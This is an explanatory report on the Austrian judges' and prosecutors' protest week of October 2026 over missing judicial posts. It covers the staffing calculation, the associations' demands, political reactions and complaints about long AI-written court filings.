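# The Austrian judges' and prosecutors' protest of October 2026 and the dispute over AI-written court filings

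## How Austrian courts and prosecutors receive and handle filings

From 12 to 16 October 2026, Austria's judges and prosecutors held almost no hearings, in protest at a shortage of posts. Posts are the budgeted full-time positions that determine how many of them the state may employ. They called the protest the "Aktionswoche für den Rechtsstaat" (week of action for the rule of law). They also said that filings written with artificial intelligence were adding to their work. A filing is any written submission to a court or prosecutor, such as a claim, motion, appeal or criminal complaint. According to News.at's *Justiz protestiert* (2026), Gernot Kanduth, president of the judges' association, told the news agency APA that some of these filings ran to 400 pages.

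Judges and prosecutors protested because of the staff shortage. AI came up as one of several added burdens, along with new laws such as the rules on seizing mobile phones. How much work a long filing causes depends largely on procedural rules that predate AI.

### The courts and the prosecution service

Austria's ordinary courts decide civil and criminal cases and have four tiers. Kanduth (2026), in *Bundesweit geschlossen für den Rechtsstaat*, counted 113 district courts (Bezirksgerichte), 20 regional courts of first instance (Landesgerichte) above them, and four higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte). The Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) is the highest court.

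Civil disputes worth up to €15,000 usually start in a district court, and larger ones in a regional court. The regional courts also hear appeals from the district courts, and the higher regional courts hear appeals in cases that began in a regional court. The Supreme Court takes a limited number of final appeals, mostly on legal questions of general importance. In criminal cases, the district courts try minor offences and the regional courts try the rest.

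Most judges work on the two lowest tiers. Justice minister Sporrer (2026) reported in a written answer to members of parliament that the district and regional courts together had 1,547 judges' posts on 1 April 2026, the higher regional courts 193 and the Supreme Court 73. Half of the district and regional posts are in the area of the Vienna higher regional court.

The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) is separate from these tiers. It hears challenges to decisions of federal authorities, many of them in asylum cases. It had 220 judges' posts on the same date, which come out of the justice ministry's allocation, so its judges are also involved in the dispute. The provinces run their own administrative courts, and the Federal Finance Court comes under the finance ministry.

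Prosecutors direct criminal investigations and bring charges. Austria had 16 general prosecutors' offices in March 2023, according to *Nationella allmänna domstolar*, a Swedish-language page on the EU's legal information site, the Europäisches Justizportal. Senior prosecutors' offices (Oberstaatsanwaltschaften) supervise them, and a specialised office handles economic crime and corruption. The justice minister heads the administration of both courts and prosecutors, according to the portal. Judges still decide cases independently, while prosecutors work in a hierarchy that leads up to the ministry.

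### Who decides how many posts there are

A post (Planstelle) allows the state to employ one person for at most one full-time job. According to *Lesehilfe zu den Budgetunterlagen 2027 und 2028*, a guide by parliament's budget office (Budgetdienst), each year's federal budget act has a staff plan (Personalplan) as an annex, which is as binding as the budget figures. The plan sets the maximum number of posts for each area of government, and no ministry may exceed that number on any day of the year. A ministry may fill a post only if its budget also covers the salary.

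The justice minister can ask for more judges' posts but cannot create them. In her answer of June 2026, Sporrer wrote that additional posts would require a change to the staff plan, and so to the budget act, which only parliament can make. The 2026 plan has 2,065 posts for judges, 230 for trainee judges and 578 for prosecutors in the justice ministry's area. The government's bill for 2027 has the same numbers, according to Parlament's *Erläuterungen zum Personalplan 2027*. These posts make up less than a quarter of the 12,516 that the finance ministry's budget document *Untergliederung 13 Justiz* lists for the justice ministry's whole area in 2027. The rest include posts for the staff of the court offices (Kanzleien), who manage files, deadlines and the service of documents.

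Once parliament sets the total number of posts, the presidents of the higher regional courts and the senior prosecutors' offices distribute the posts among the courts and offices below them. They can also move posts during the year as caseloads change.

The ministry uses its own staffing calculation (Personalanforderungsrechnung) to estimate from caseloads how many posts are needed. The estimate does not bind parliament and can stay well above the staff plan for years. Austria can therefore have a shortage of judges without any vacancies. According to Sporrer, every judge's and prosecutor's post in the country was filled on 1 April 2026. The associations want parliament to create more posts, so better recruitment for existing ones would not meet their demand.

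New posts would also take time to have an effect, because trainee judges need several years of preparation. However, the ministry has lately appointed many people who had already passed the bar or notarial examination and need less preparation.

### Who may file without a lawyer

Whether a party to a civil case must have a lawyer depends on the sum in dispute, the type of case and the court. The general rule is in § 27 of the Code of Civil Procedure (Zivilprozessordnung). The table follows the Europäisches Justizportal page *Einleitung eines Gerichtsverfahrens*, which describes the rules as of December 2025.

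| Type of case | Does the claimant need a lawyer? |
|---|---|
| District court, dispute worth up to €5,000 | No |
| District court, dispute worth more than €5,000 | Yes, with the exception in the next row |
| Cases that go to a district court whatever their value, such as family, tenancy, boundary and disturbance-of-possession disputes | No |
| Non-contentious proceedings, such as custody of children, adult guardianship, inheritance and land register matters | No |
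| Regional court, ordinary civil and commercial claims | Yes, as a rule |
| Regional court, labour and social security claims | No |

Tenants, and employees suing their employers, can bring disputes worth far more than the €5,000 limit without a lawyer. If self-represented parties (people who take part without a lawyer) send in long filings, they probably do so mainly in tenancy and employment cases. A June 2026 draft of the act accompanying the budget left the lawyer requirement unchanged. According to Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to the draft, the planned changes in civil procedure were confined to the value limits for appeals.

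People who cannot pay for a case without putting their basic living needs at risk can apply for legal aid, even before they bring a claim. According to the Europäisches Justizportal, the judge must explain to parties without a lawyer their procedural rights and duties and the legal consequences of what they do or fail to do. A self-represented party may therefore take up more of a court's time than a represented one, even when the filing is short.

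A criminal complaint (Anzeige) has no such threshold. Under § 80 of the Code of Criminal Procedure (Strafprozessordnung), anyone who learns of an offence may report it to the police or to a prosecutor. The person needs no lawyer and need not be the victim.

### How a filing arrives and what happens to it

A claimant can file a paper claim by post, at the court's counter or in its letterbox. The claim needs a handwritten signature, and the claimant should supply one copy for the court and one for each opponent. A claimant who has no lawyer and is not required to have one can also go to the district court on its weekly consultation day (Amtstag) and dictate the claim to an official.

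There are two ways to file electronically. The Elektronischer Rechtsverkehr is a closed system for registered users, which suits lawyers and others who litigate often. JustizOnline is a public website where anyone with the state's digital identity, ID Austria, can fill in a form and attach documents for a court or a prosecutor's office. A claim sent by ordinary e-mail is inadmissible, and correcting the mistake later does not preserve the deadline. A fax does not meet the formal requirements either, but the sender can fix this by delivering the original.

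Anyone who sues only for money, up to €75,000, must use the standard form for a payment order. The court issues the order without a hearing, and an ordinary case begins only if the opponent objects. For most other claims, the claimant decides how to present the case and how much to attach. The court fee usually depends on the sum in dispute, so a longer claim does not cost more to file.

The court first checks whether the claim is in order. If something is missing, it sets the claimant a deadline to correct it and warns of the consequences of missing the deadline. A district court then normally sends the claim to the opponent and summons both sides to a hearing. A regional court also orders the opponent to reply in writing, through a lawyer. At the first hearing, the judge discusses with the parties how the case will proceed and sets a timetable. A very long claim burdens the opponent as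 well as the court, because the opponent also has to read it and often pays a lawyer to do so.

### Why length costs time

A judge may not ignore a filing because it is long. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank in Austria, guarantees a fair hearing. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that a court must properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence, but need not answer every argument in detail. A judge can therefore deal with a 400-page filing in a short judgment, but still has to read all of it because the one relevant fact could be anywhere in it.

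A judge who overlooks a decisive point gives the losing side a ground of appeal. If an unlawful step has deprived a party of the chance to be heard, § 477 of the Code of Civil Procedure makes the judgment void. Under § 86a of the Code, judges can reject a filing that is so confused that they cannot tell what it requests, or one that only repeats points already settled. But they have to read a good part of it to establish that, and the provision is of little use against a filing that is orderly, fluent and mostly irrelevant.

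Prosecutors apply a different test, that of initial suspicion (Anfangsverdacht). Under § 1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, it exists when specific indications support the assumption that someone has committed an offence. Under § 2, the police and prosecutors must investigate every such suspicion on their own initiative, except for offences that only the victim can prosecute. If there is no initial suspicion, the prosecutor does not open an investigation and informs the person who complained. Someone must therefore read each complaint and separate specific indications from mere assertion, and must do this many times over if the complaint accuses ten people of several offences each.

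Other staff can take on part of the work. Sporrer lists legal associates, who research points of law and prepare large files, and procedural managers, who organise hearings and draft routine orders. The judge or prosecutor still decides what matters in a filing. Sporrer pointed out that, under the statute on their service, their salary covers all additional work, apart from allowances for on-call and emergency duty. More reading therefore does not immediately raise the wage bill, but judges and prosecutors must either do it in the evenings and at weekends or let other cases wait.

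### What a language model does

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that write by making such predictions repeatedly. A user who describes a quarrel with a landlord and asks for a statement of claim gets pages of orderly legal prose within minutes, and can ask for more at almost no cost. The model writes citations by prediction too, so it can invent a court decision or a section of a statute, complete with a plausible reference number. Models that look up sources while they write make this mistake less often, but a reader still has to check each citation.

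An AI-written filing is one that an AI model has drafted wholly or largely, whoever signs it. In his News.at interview, Kanduth attributed the ever longer filings mainly to self-represented parties, but also to lawyers. He complained that AI needs very little time to write 400 pages, while a person needs many times as long to read them. At two minutes a page, a speed assumed for illustration, reading them would take more than 13 hours, not including time to check the citations.

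### The parties to the dispute

Three professional associations organised the protest week. The judges' association (Vereinigung der österreichischen Richterinnen und Richter), under Kanduth, was the most visible. The other two were the prosecutors' association and the public service union GÖD's section for judges and prosecutors (GÖD-Bundesvertretung Richterinnen und Richter, Staatsanwältinnen und Staatsanwälte), chaired by Martin Ulrich. *Entwurf eines Budgetbegleitgesetzes 2027-2028* (2026), the union section's opinion on the June draft, put the shortage at around 250 judges' posts and 60 to 70 prosecutors' posts.

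The heads of all the ordinary courts backed the plan for a protest week in a joint declaration, which Kanduth announced in August. Their support was notable because they manage the courts within an administration the minister leads.

The justice minister, Anna Sporrer of the Social Democrats (SPÖ), has been in office since March 2025 in a three-party coalition. She has to defend a budget that includes no additional posts for judges and prosecutors, while the associations say their shortage figures come from her own ministry's staffing calculation.

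## The protest week of 12 to 16 October 2026 and what followed

The associations had hoped for more posts for judges and prosecutors, but the draft budget for 2027 and 2028 that the Austrian government presented in early June 2026 left the number unchanged. Kanduth told APA, in the interview News.at published in September, that politicians had led judges to expect a noticeable increase and that the justice spokespeople of all parties had been sympathetic in talks. Sporrer pointed out that the judiciary's posts were exempt from the general staff cuts in the federal administration, according to *Die Justiz steht still* (2026), a programme page of the Austrian public radio station Ö1.

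Because the budget covers two years, the next regular chance to raise the number of posts would come with the 2029 budget. Parliament can amend the staff plan earlier, but the associations would have to persuade it to do so while the government is trying to save money.

### The announcement and the choice of date

On 22 June the three professional associations announced a week without hearings in October. According to Kurier's *Justiz kündigt Protestwoche gegen fehlende Personalaufstockung an* (2026), they gave the missing posts as the reason and said that the protest was not directed against people who need the courts. They added that digitalisation and artificial intelligence could not solve the problem in the short term. Kurier's account mentions AI only in this context, and the complaint about AI-written filings came later.

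The associations chose the date to mark when judges have already done a full year's work. Kanduth put the average workload at around 120 percent of what one post should carry. At that rate, judges do twelve months' work in about ten. The week's slogan was "100 % erreicht. Was jetzt?" (100 percent reached. What now?), meaning that no posts exist for the work done after that point.

At a workload of 120 percent, judges complete a year's work at the end of October, the date given in the June announcement. The protest began almost three weeks earlier, on 12 October. Judges would need a workload of about 128 percent to complete a year's work by then. The union for court staff nevertheless claimed that every hour from 12 October onwards lacked sufficient staff cover.

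### From August to the opening press conference

The heads of the courts gave two reasons for the support they declared in August, according to Oberlandesgericht Graz's *Breite Unterstützung für die Aktionswoche für den Rechtsstaat* (2026), a version of their statement on the judiciary's website. They wanted to warn of a danger to the rule of law. They also wrote that, as representatives of the employer with a duty of care to their staff, they had to stand up for the health of everyone who works in the courts. They listed AI in filings as a burden, alongside the analysis of seized phones and rising caseloads in many areas.

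According to Kanduth, the court heads also asked for Rechtspfleger and judges with reduced workloads to be compensated for expected losses of real income, a demand that received little attention. Rechtspfleger are court officers who decide certain routine matters themselves, such as entries in the land register.

The union for court staff joined on 14 September. GÖD-Justizgewerkschaft (2026) put the shortage of qualified Rechtspfleger at around 200 and warned that the whole system could collapse without more staff. These employees run the court offices and counters, so without them the protest would mainly have affected the courtrooms.

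In his APA interview, published on 26 September, Kanduth repeated the demand for posts, criticised new laws that create work without staff to do it, and made his remark about 400-page filings. The last remark was the most widely repeated. *Österrikes domare lägger ner arbetet* (Colliander, 2026), a report for the Swedish business site Realtid, said in its headline that Austria's judges were stopping work and drowning in AI. The article gives the staff shortage as the reason for the protest and AI as one addition to the workload, which matches what the organisers said.

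The protest week opened on 12 October with a press conference in Vienna's Palace of Justice. According to trend's *Justiz protestiert gegen "eklatante Unterbesetzung"* (2026), Ulrich acknowledged that Sporrer had been sympathetic to the demand, but said that nothing had come of it in the budget negotiations and that the posts had melted away "like snow in the sun". He said colleagues regularly work at weekends and sometimes on holiday or even on sick leave. Anna-Maria Wukovits, vice-president of the prosecutors' association, spoke of a flood of criminal complaints and said that prosecutors often had to deal with submissions written with AI. She also blamed new rules on seizing phones and reimbursing defence costs.

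### The demands

At the press conference, Kanduth demanded 100 additional posts within a year as a first step, about a third of the shortage the associations claimed at the time. Ulrich called for a staged plan for the rest, and Colliander reports that the plan should lead to full staffing within two to three years. Kanduth had conceded in September that the state could not fill 300 posts overnight.

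He also proposed paying for the new posts with revenue from a recent six percent increase in court fees, which by his account brings in €10 million to €11 million. He estimated that this would fund 70 posts. At €140,000 a year per post, the figure he had used in September, the first 100 posts would cost €14 million, so the higher fees would cover most of the first step. The calculation assumes that the finance ministry would let the courts keep the extra revenue.

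If politicians refused, Kanduth said, the associations' governing bodies would discuss further measures.

### What stopped and what went on

The joint announcement in June ruled out hearings, the issuing of decisions and advice appointments on the district courts' consultation day. It exempted urgent matters. The court staff union's advice to its members in September was more detailed, and Summer's editorial of 6 November for the judges' association described what had happened in practice. The account below draws on all three.

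| Area of work | During the protest week |
|---|---|
| Hearings and questioning | Courts kept them to a minimum or adjourned them |
| Written decisions | Courts held back final decisions that could wait |
| Consultation-day appointments | Non-urgent appointments did not take place |
| Counter service | The court staff union advised offices to suspend it |
| Detention cases | Continued |
| Matters with legal deadlines | Continued |
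| Interim injunctions | Continued |

The exemptions cover cases in which a week's delay could cause harm that a court cannot later undo. A suspect in custody has a right to a prompt decision on whether the detention may continue. An interim injunction may be needed to keep a violent partner away from the home or to stop someone from moving assets out of reach.

In civil cases, the time limit for an appeal starts when the written decision is delivered to the parties. If a judge holds back the written decision, the winning side waits longer before it can enforce the judgment, even if the judge decided the case weeks earlier.

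The exemptions also left out many cases that are pressing for the people involved. Ö1 named care allowances, custody, divorce and challenges to dismissal as areas where long waits can be especially hard. These cases are not automatically urgent under the law, so some probably had to wait another week or more.

### How many took part

Summer's *Nach der Aktionswoche* (2026) puts the number of hearings held across Austria during the protest week at about 300, around four percent of the usual 7,000 or so. Both numbers come from the judges' association, which had an interest in showing a complete standstill but was also in a good position to count, since the heads of the courts supported the protest. *Unbezahlte Mehrarbeit* (2026), in the tabloid Heute, gave a similar range of 300 to 400 hearings out of about 7,000. It appeared on the afternoon of the first day, so the range must have been a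 forecast.

The associations had given 16 weeks' notice, so many judges will have scheduled no hearings for that week. The difference between the two numbers therefore does not mean that courts cancelled 6,700 hearings. Parties whose cases would otherwise have been heard that week may have received a later date without learning why.

Summer also wrote that all colleagues took part. The count of hearings cannot establish that, because it does not show how many judges spent the week writing judgments and contains little about prosecutors, who do much of their work outside the courtroom.

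The largest event the association mentions was an assembly at the Vienna criminal court on 14 October. Summer gave the attendance as 485. MeinBezirk's *Justiz am Limit* (2026) also reported that 485 judges, prosecutors and trainee judges "are said to" have joined. The 2026 staff plan has 2,873 posts for these three groups nationwide, so the attendance equalled about a sixth of those posts.

They met in the large jury courtroom, where no trials took place that week. A commercial court judge argued that companies invest only where courts enforce contracts quickly. A family judge said children always suffer when divorces drag on. A senior prosecutor from the office for economic crime and corruption said the government has budgeted for revenue from fighting fraud, but will get it only if someone is there to do the work. Courts elsewhere held information events, and the associations had also planned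 minutes of silence in the provinces.

### A strike or a postponement

Some press coverage described the protest as a strike. Heute's *Rechtsstaat in Gefahr* (2026) called it a "Justiz-Streik" (judicial strike), and MeinBezirk linked to one of its earlier articles under a headline about courts on strike. The organisers called it a week of action.

In the usual legal sense, a strike is a collective refusal by employees to do work they owe, in order to put pressure on their employer. The protest week had some of these features, since judges and prosecutors acted together, at a time they had agreed in advance, to obtain something from the state that employs them.

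Other features suggest a postponement rather than a strike. Judges set the dates of their own hearings, so leaving a week free is within their normal powers. The court staff union told its members to reduce or adjourn hearings only "as far as legally permissible", and urgent work continued. The adjourned work still had to be done, normally by the same judge, because Austrian courts allocate cases under a schedule fixed in advance. The court heads, who described themselves as the employer's representatives, expressly supported the protest, which would be very unusual in a strike.

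"Postponement" is therefore more accurate than "strike", although the difference is small. Judges normally choose hearing dates to suit the case and the parties, but that week they chose them to support a campaign. A litigant who had waited months for a hearing could reasonably have called that a strike. The organisers kept urgent cases going and stayed within the procedural rules, so they did not have to test whether Austrian judges have a right to strike.

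### Supporters and critics

Support also came from well outside the courts. The association of criminal defence lawyers (VÖStV), whose members face prosecutors in court, backed the protest, warning that anyone who saves on the judiciary saves on the rule of law. The prosecutors' office for economic crime and corruption issued its own statement of support. The journalist Georg Renner also sided with the judges in *Ohne Recht ist alles nichts*, published in a newsletter of the magazine DATUM. He described the cost of full staffing, about €45 million a year, as almost trivial in a federal budget of more than €120 billion.

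Politicians from both opposition and government parties endorsed the protest week and used it to blame each other. Alma Zadić, justice spokeswoman of the Greens and a former justice minister, supported it in full, according to Grüne's *Zadić zur Aktionswoche der Justiz* (2026). She accused the coalition of budgeting for standstill for years to come, and recalled that the budget had grown by 50 percent and more than 600 posts had been added during her time in office. A day later Selma Yildirim, justice spokeswoman of Sporrer's party, the SPÖ, also backed the protest, but her press release (SPÖ, 2026) blames previous governments for failing to provide more staff and for wasting billions through COFAG, the agency that paid out pandemic aid to businesses.

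The two accounts can be reconciled, because few of Zadić's 600 posts can have been for judges. Kanduth said the number of judges had grown by only three percent since 2016, which would be about 60 people at the present size of the judiciary.

According to Colliander, the public broadcaster ORF quoted Sporrer as supporting the protest, although she could not say when the courts would get relief. In her first reaction, on 12 October, she said that the government first had to put the state's finances in order.

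Open criticism was rare. Ö1 raised the possibility of alarmism at a time when the state has to save, but only in a question to its guest, Kanduth. Two mediators, Stephan Proksch and Klaus Voithofer, came closest to dissent by using the protest to promote a different remedy. According to APA-OTS's *STREIK DER RICHTER*INNEN* (2026), they wrote an open letter to Sporrer and started a petition for more mediation in court disputes. They cited a University of Innsbruck study in which mediation wholly or partly resolved the conflict in 84 percent of proceedings. That rate probably doesn't apply to the average lawsuit, because people who agree to mediation are more likely to be willing to settle.

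Summer wrote that the public understood the protest very well. She relied on messages to the judges' association and on personal conversations. This is weak evidence, because people whose hearings had been moved had little reason to write to the association.

### The resolution of November

Summer was much less satisfied with the politicians. She said their response consisted of general references to moving posts, planned AI applications, and 17 further measures from the task review (Aufgabenkritik), the ministry's search for duties that courts and prosecutors could drop or simplify. The measures were not due to take effect until 1 April 2027. She complained that nobody had explained where the posts to be moved would come from.

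Meanwhile, the government had sent out for comment a draft law that would add to the courts' work. It was aimed at SLAPPs, abusive lawsuits meant to intimidate critics, and would require courts to examine whether a claim is a SLAPP and to handle these cases quickly. Summer welcomed the purpose but objected that the government, in its impact assessment, had again denied any need for extra staff.

On 26 November the general assembly of the judges' association and the extended leadership of the union section for judges and prosecutors adopted a joint resolution. The association published it on 29 November, and a press release followed the next day. Kanduth (2026), in *Fast 400 Planstellen fehlen. Die Bundesregierung muss rasch handeln*, set out the resolution's two main points: that Chancellor Christian Stocker of the conservative ÖVP should call a justice summit soon, and that by the end of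 January 2027 the government should present a binding plan for creating and filling additional posts. The title gives a higher estimate of the shortage, almost 400 posts, compared with 310 to 320 in October.

According to News.at's *Richter und Staatsanwälte fordern Justizgipfel* (2026), the associations want Stocker, Sporrer, finance minister Markus Marterbauer and Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible for the public service, to attend the summit. They want it to settle the stages in which the government will close the gap and how it will pay for the posts.

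In November the associations changed their approach. In October they had asked for a number of posts, and the justice minister, who agreed with much of what they said, had replied. Now they turned to the people who control the money and the staff plan, and they asked for a plan first. The government could agree to a plan within two months, whereas finding 100 trained judges and prosecutors would take longer.

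According to the resolution, the task review and AI are not sufficient relief. The associations reserve the right to take further action if no noticeable improvement in staffing is in sight by the end of January.

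## The case for more judges and prosecutors

The associations say that judges and prosecutors already do far more work than their posts are meant to cover, and that the ministry's own figures prove it. They also complain that parliament keeps passing laws that create more work without adding staff. Austrian courts are still fast, but Kanduth says this is only because judges regularly work evenings and weekends for no extra pay. He told News.at that many of them show mental and physical effects of the strain, and that experienced colleagues say they cannot bear the pressure much longer. When one falls ill or resigns, the others have to take on even more work.

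The ministry accepts that the courts need more people. *Weniger ist mehr!* (Ulrich, 2025), an editorial in the judges' journal Österreichische Richterzeitung, reports that the ministry acknowledged this to the associations in mid-2025 without naming a number. A year later, the ministry told the newspaper Kurier that simpler procedures and digitalisation would bring some relief but not fully make up for the additional staff needed (Weichhart, *100 Akten gleichzeitig*, 2026). The two sides disagree about how many posts are missing and when the state can pay for them.

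### How the ministry calculates the number of posts

The current version of the staffing calculation dates from 2009. BMJ's *Anfragebeantwortung* (2010), the justice ministry's answer to a parliamentary question, describes how the ministry and the consultancy Deloitte built it. They had about 835 judges and prosecutors at 30 district courts, 11 regional courts and 5 prosecutors' offices record their working time. Each case had a card, and anyone who worked on the case noted their time on it. Separate cards covered work not tied to a single case, such as court administration.

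The ministry turns these records into posts in four steps:

1. It adds up the time recorded for each type of case and divides it by the number of cases, which gives an average time per case.
2. It multiplies this average by the number of cases of that type that arrive in a year.
3. It adds up the results for all types and divides the total by the hours one judge works in a year. This is the number of judges needed.
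4. It compares that number with the judges available. If a court needs 120 judges and has 100, the load is 120 percent.

The 2010 answer lists the averages, evidently in minutes. An ordinary civil dispute at a district court counts for 280 minutes, a tenancy dispute for 115 and a contested family case for 382. At a regional court, a claim for damages counts for 1,403 minutes and a jury trial for 3,311, or about 55 hours.

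Suppose a district court receives 1,000 ordinary civil disputes and 1,000 tenancy disputes in a year. By these averages, the cases would take 395,000 minutes, or about 6,580 hours. If a judge works 1,650 hours a year, a figure assumed for this example, the court needs four judges. With three and a half, its workload would be 114 percent of its capacity.

### What the calculation leaves out

The average times are now 17 years old, and the ministry has no immediate plans to measure them again. Sporrer wrote in June 2026 that an update would have to wait until the courts had introduced the digital file and AI applications everywhere and had used them long enough to produce reliable data.

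The calculation counts a case for the same number of minutes whether the claim has 4 pages or 400. Reading 400 pages at two minutes a page takes almost three times the average for an entire civil dispute at a district court. The calculated need rises if AI leads people to bring more cases, but not if it only makes each case longer. The shortage that the associations derive from the calculation therefore doesn't account for long AI-written filings.

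The calculation leaves out other kinds of complexity for the same reason. It counts 468 minutes for the insolvency of a small firm and the same for that of a company with thousands of creditors. Averages like this can still give an accurate total as long as the mix of large and small cases stays the same. Ulrich said at the October press conference that cases have become more complex. If he is right, the calculation understates the need.

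The calculation could also overstate the need. According to the European Commission's *Bericht über die Rechtsstaatlichkeit 2026*, its yearly review of the rule of law in Austria, the courts now handle 90 percent of new cases digitally. Legal associates and procedural managers do work that judges used to do. The judges who recorded their time in the survey also had an interest in high figures, although the ministry checked the results and left out two offices whose data it could not explain. Kanduth calls the calculation very frugal, and he may be right, but only a new survey could establish that.

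Sporrer added that the results are averages, which are meaningful for the country as a whole but less accurate for smaller units. A single court cannot use its own workload to prove that it is two judges short.

### What the figures show for judges

Sporrer's answer gives the load for each year from 2020 to 2025, and the table converts it into a number of missing judges. This rough estimate assumes that the district and regional courts had 1,478 judges throughout, the number Kanduth gives for today, and that slightly under half of them worked at district courts, as at the time of the survey. The last column shows what others reported at the time. The first figure comes from GÖD's *Editorial September 2024* (2024), the second from the presidents of the four higher regional courts, whom Ulrich cites in his editorial, and the third from Kanduth at the October press conference.

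| Year | Load, district courts | Load, regional courts | Missing judges, estimated | Missing judges, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 101.1% | 96.3% | none | |
| 2021 | 102.1% | 97.6% | none | |
| 2022 | 105.3% | 101.6% | 50 | |
| 2023 | 112.3% | 106.7% | 140 | more than 100 (early 2024) |
| 2024 | 115.6% | 108.7% | 175 | almost 200 (November 2024) |
| 2025 | 120.2% | 110.6% | 225 | about 225 (early 2026) |

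The associations' reported figures closely match the ministry's load figures, so the associations have not inflated them. By the ministry's measure, the courts had enough judges in 2020 and 2021, and the whole shortage has developed since. The shortage affects every region, and in 2025 district court load ranged from 114 percent in the Innsbruck area to 123 percent in the Linz area.

Kanduth's average load of "around 120 percent" is slightly too high. It is correct for the district courts, but the regional courts were at 111 percent in 2025, and the two together come to about 115 percent. His own numbers give a similar result, since he says the two types of court have 1,478 judges and need over 1,700. A need of exactly 1,700 would mean a load of 115 percent, and a shortage of 250 judges would mean 117 percent. At 117 percent, judges finish a year's work about a week after the ten-month mark.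 A 40-hour week becomes about 47 hours, which is still close to the six-day week Kanduth describes.

Sporrer's answer lists 1,547 posts at these courts, 69 more than the number of judges Kanduth gives, possibly because some judges are on leave or on assignment elsewhere. Using the higher figure would raise the estimated shortage for 2025 only from 225 to 235.

### Why the number of missing posts varies

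Between July and November 2026, newspapers reported shortages of 220 to almost 400 posts. The lower figures cover only judges. Weichhart put the shortage at about 220 in July, and the association said "more than 250" in October. Another figure, 320, includes about 70 prosecutors. Penz (2026), in *Aktionswoche für Rechtsstaat*, attributed it to Julia Juri-Poier, who heads the association's section in Styria.

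The reported shortage rose from 225 to more than 250 judges within a year, possibly because the workload kept rising. The workload grew by the equivalent of about 47 judges between 2024 and 2025, so the shortage could have reached 260 by October 2026. Alternatively, the association may have added posts for new laws. Kanduth told News.at that recent legislation alone required more than 30 additional posts at the civil and criminal courts. This explanation is supported by Ulrich, who wrote in 2025 that the associations' figure combined the staffing calculation with rising caseloads and the effects of new laws. If so, the figure includes the associations' own estimates as well as the ministry's calculation.

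At the end of November the associations reported almost 400 missing posts, and Heute's *Personalnot in der Justiz* (2026) put the number at 380. According to News.at, the resolution said the situation had worsened dramatically. But at a rate of about 47 judges a year, the shortage would have grown by only six in the six weeks since the protest. Most of the difference from the earlier figure of 320 probably comes from counting more courts. Kanduth had said in September that the Federal Administrative Court needed at least 40 more posts because of new laws. Adding these gives 360, and continued growth and rounding could account for the rest.

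On 4 December Sporrer announced 41 additional posts, about a tenth of what the associations now demand. The Richtervereinigung's *Zusätzliche Planstellen sind ein erster Schritt* (2026) welcomes them as a first step but objects that they come at the expense of support staff.

### What the posts would cost and who could fill them

Kanduth's figure is €140,000 a year per post, so 320 posts would cost about €45 million a year and 380 about €53 million. That figure is plausible. According to CEPEJ (2025), the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, an Austrian judge starts on 1.6 times the average salary, and a Supreme Court judge earns 4.4 times the average. In 2024 those salaries were about €69,000 and €191,000 a year before tax, not counting the employer's contributions.

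The Austrian government told the European Commission that it spent €2.385 billion on justice in 2025. Filling 320 posts would increase that by about 1.9 percent. Court fees covered 45 percent of the 2025 total, so people who go to court already pay for a large part of the system.

Marion Fischer, a judge at the regional court in St. Pölten and a union official, proposed a cheaper option to Weichhart. Judges spend much of their time on tasks such as legal aid decisions and calculating expert witnesses' fees. Fischer would hire more court office staff, who cost much less than judges and could take over some of this work. The state could therefore cover part of the missing hours with other employees, which is a weakness in converting workload directly into judges' posts.

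Besides money, recruitment and training are obstacles to adding judges. The ministry appointed 136 trainee judges in 2024 but only 77 in 2025, partly because it had fewer posts to fill. After learning that the 2025 and 2026 budgets contained no new posts, it at first appointed only four candidates from a group in Vienna that members of parliament put at 17. This suggests that suitable applicants were available there, but the European Commission reports growing difficulty in recruiting qualified staff. To fill 100 extra posts in one year, the ministry would need many more new judges than it trained in 2025, in addition to replacements for those who retire.

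### Why the work has grown

More cases are part of the explanation. CEPEJ's figures imply about 73,000 new contested civil and commercial cases in 2022 and 84,000 in 2024, an increase of 15 percent. But there were about 95,000 in 2014, so the civil courts are not facing record numbers. These cases are only part of the judges' work, which also includes criminal trials, guardianship, inheritance and insolvency.

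The associations put more emphasis on new laws. They most often mention the rules on seizing mobile phones, which parliament passed at the end of 2024. Prosecutors could previously order a seizure themselves. Now they generally need a judge's approval before the police may seize a phone for its data, which adds a step for both prosecutors and judges in many investigations. Ulrich described these rules as particularly labour-intensive, and the European Commission reports that prosecutors still complain about the paperwork. Another law increased what the state pays towards the defence costs of people who are acquitted, and each claim has to be examined.

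Other changes attracted less attention. GÖD's *Richterliches Forderungspapier Bundesregierung* (2024), a list of the judges' demands to the next government, names amendments to land register law, company law and the criminal code. Ulrich also cites the freedom of information act, in force since September 2025, and a duty to publish more court decisions.

The government has to estimate the staff needed for every bill. Ulrich complains that these assessments regularly show no significant extra work. That may be true of a single amendment, he writes, but the effects add up. Summer puts the total for recent years at 30 to 40 posts and says that parliament has created none of them. Sporrer appears to contradict this, answering that the staff plans for 2020 to 2024 provided 70 posts for judges and 88 for prosecutors, not least because of the needs identified in such assessments. Both statements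 can be true if Summer means the laws passed since then, because the budgets from 2025 onwards contain no new posts.

Wukovits and Kanduth also blame AI-written filings. None of the sources puts a number of posts on this part of the work.

### The evidence for prosecutors

The associations say that about 70 prosecutors are missing, up from 45 in mid-2025. This figure is less well supported than the one for judges, because the ministry no longer uses its staffing calculation for prosecutors. According to Sporrer, the survey took place while a major reform of criminal procedure was still being introduced, and the recorded times were soon outdated because the reform had changed the role of prosecutors in investigations. The ministry suspended the calculation in agreement with the prosecutors' representatives and now estimates staffing needs internally from the number of new cases. Kanduth says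 that the figure of 60 to 70 also comes from ministry data, but outsiders cannot check it against a published workload as they can for judges.

Wukovits reported at the press conference that each prosecutor in Vienna has 40 to 60 open investigations on average. How much work this is depends on how long an investigation takes. By the old averages, an investigation of an adult took 317 minutes, so 40 to 60 of them would be five to eight weeks' work. But the ministry has abandoned these averages as outdated, and a large fraud case can take years. Judging the workload would require knowing how many new cases a prosecutor receives each month and how many they complete.

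Comparisons with other countries support the prosecutors more strongly. According to CEPEJ, Austria had 4.5 prosecutors per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, while the EU median was 11.4. CEPEJ counts only 412 prosecutors, although the 2026 staff plan has 578 posts. Even 578 prosecutors would bring the rate to only 6.3, just over half the median. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it is not a direct measure of missing posts because prosecutors' duties vary between countries.

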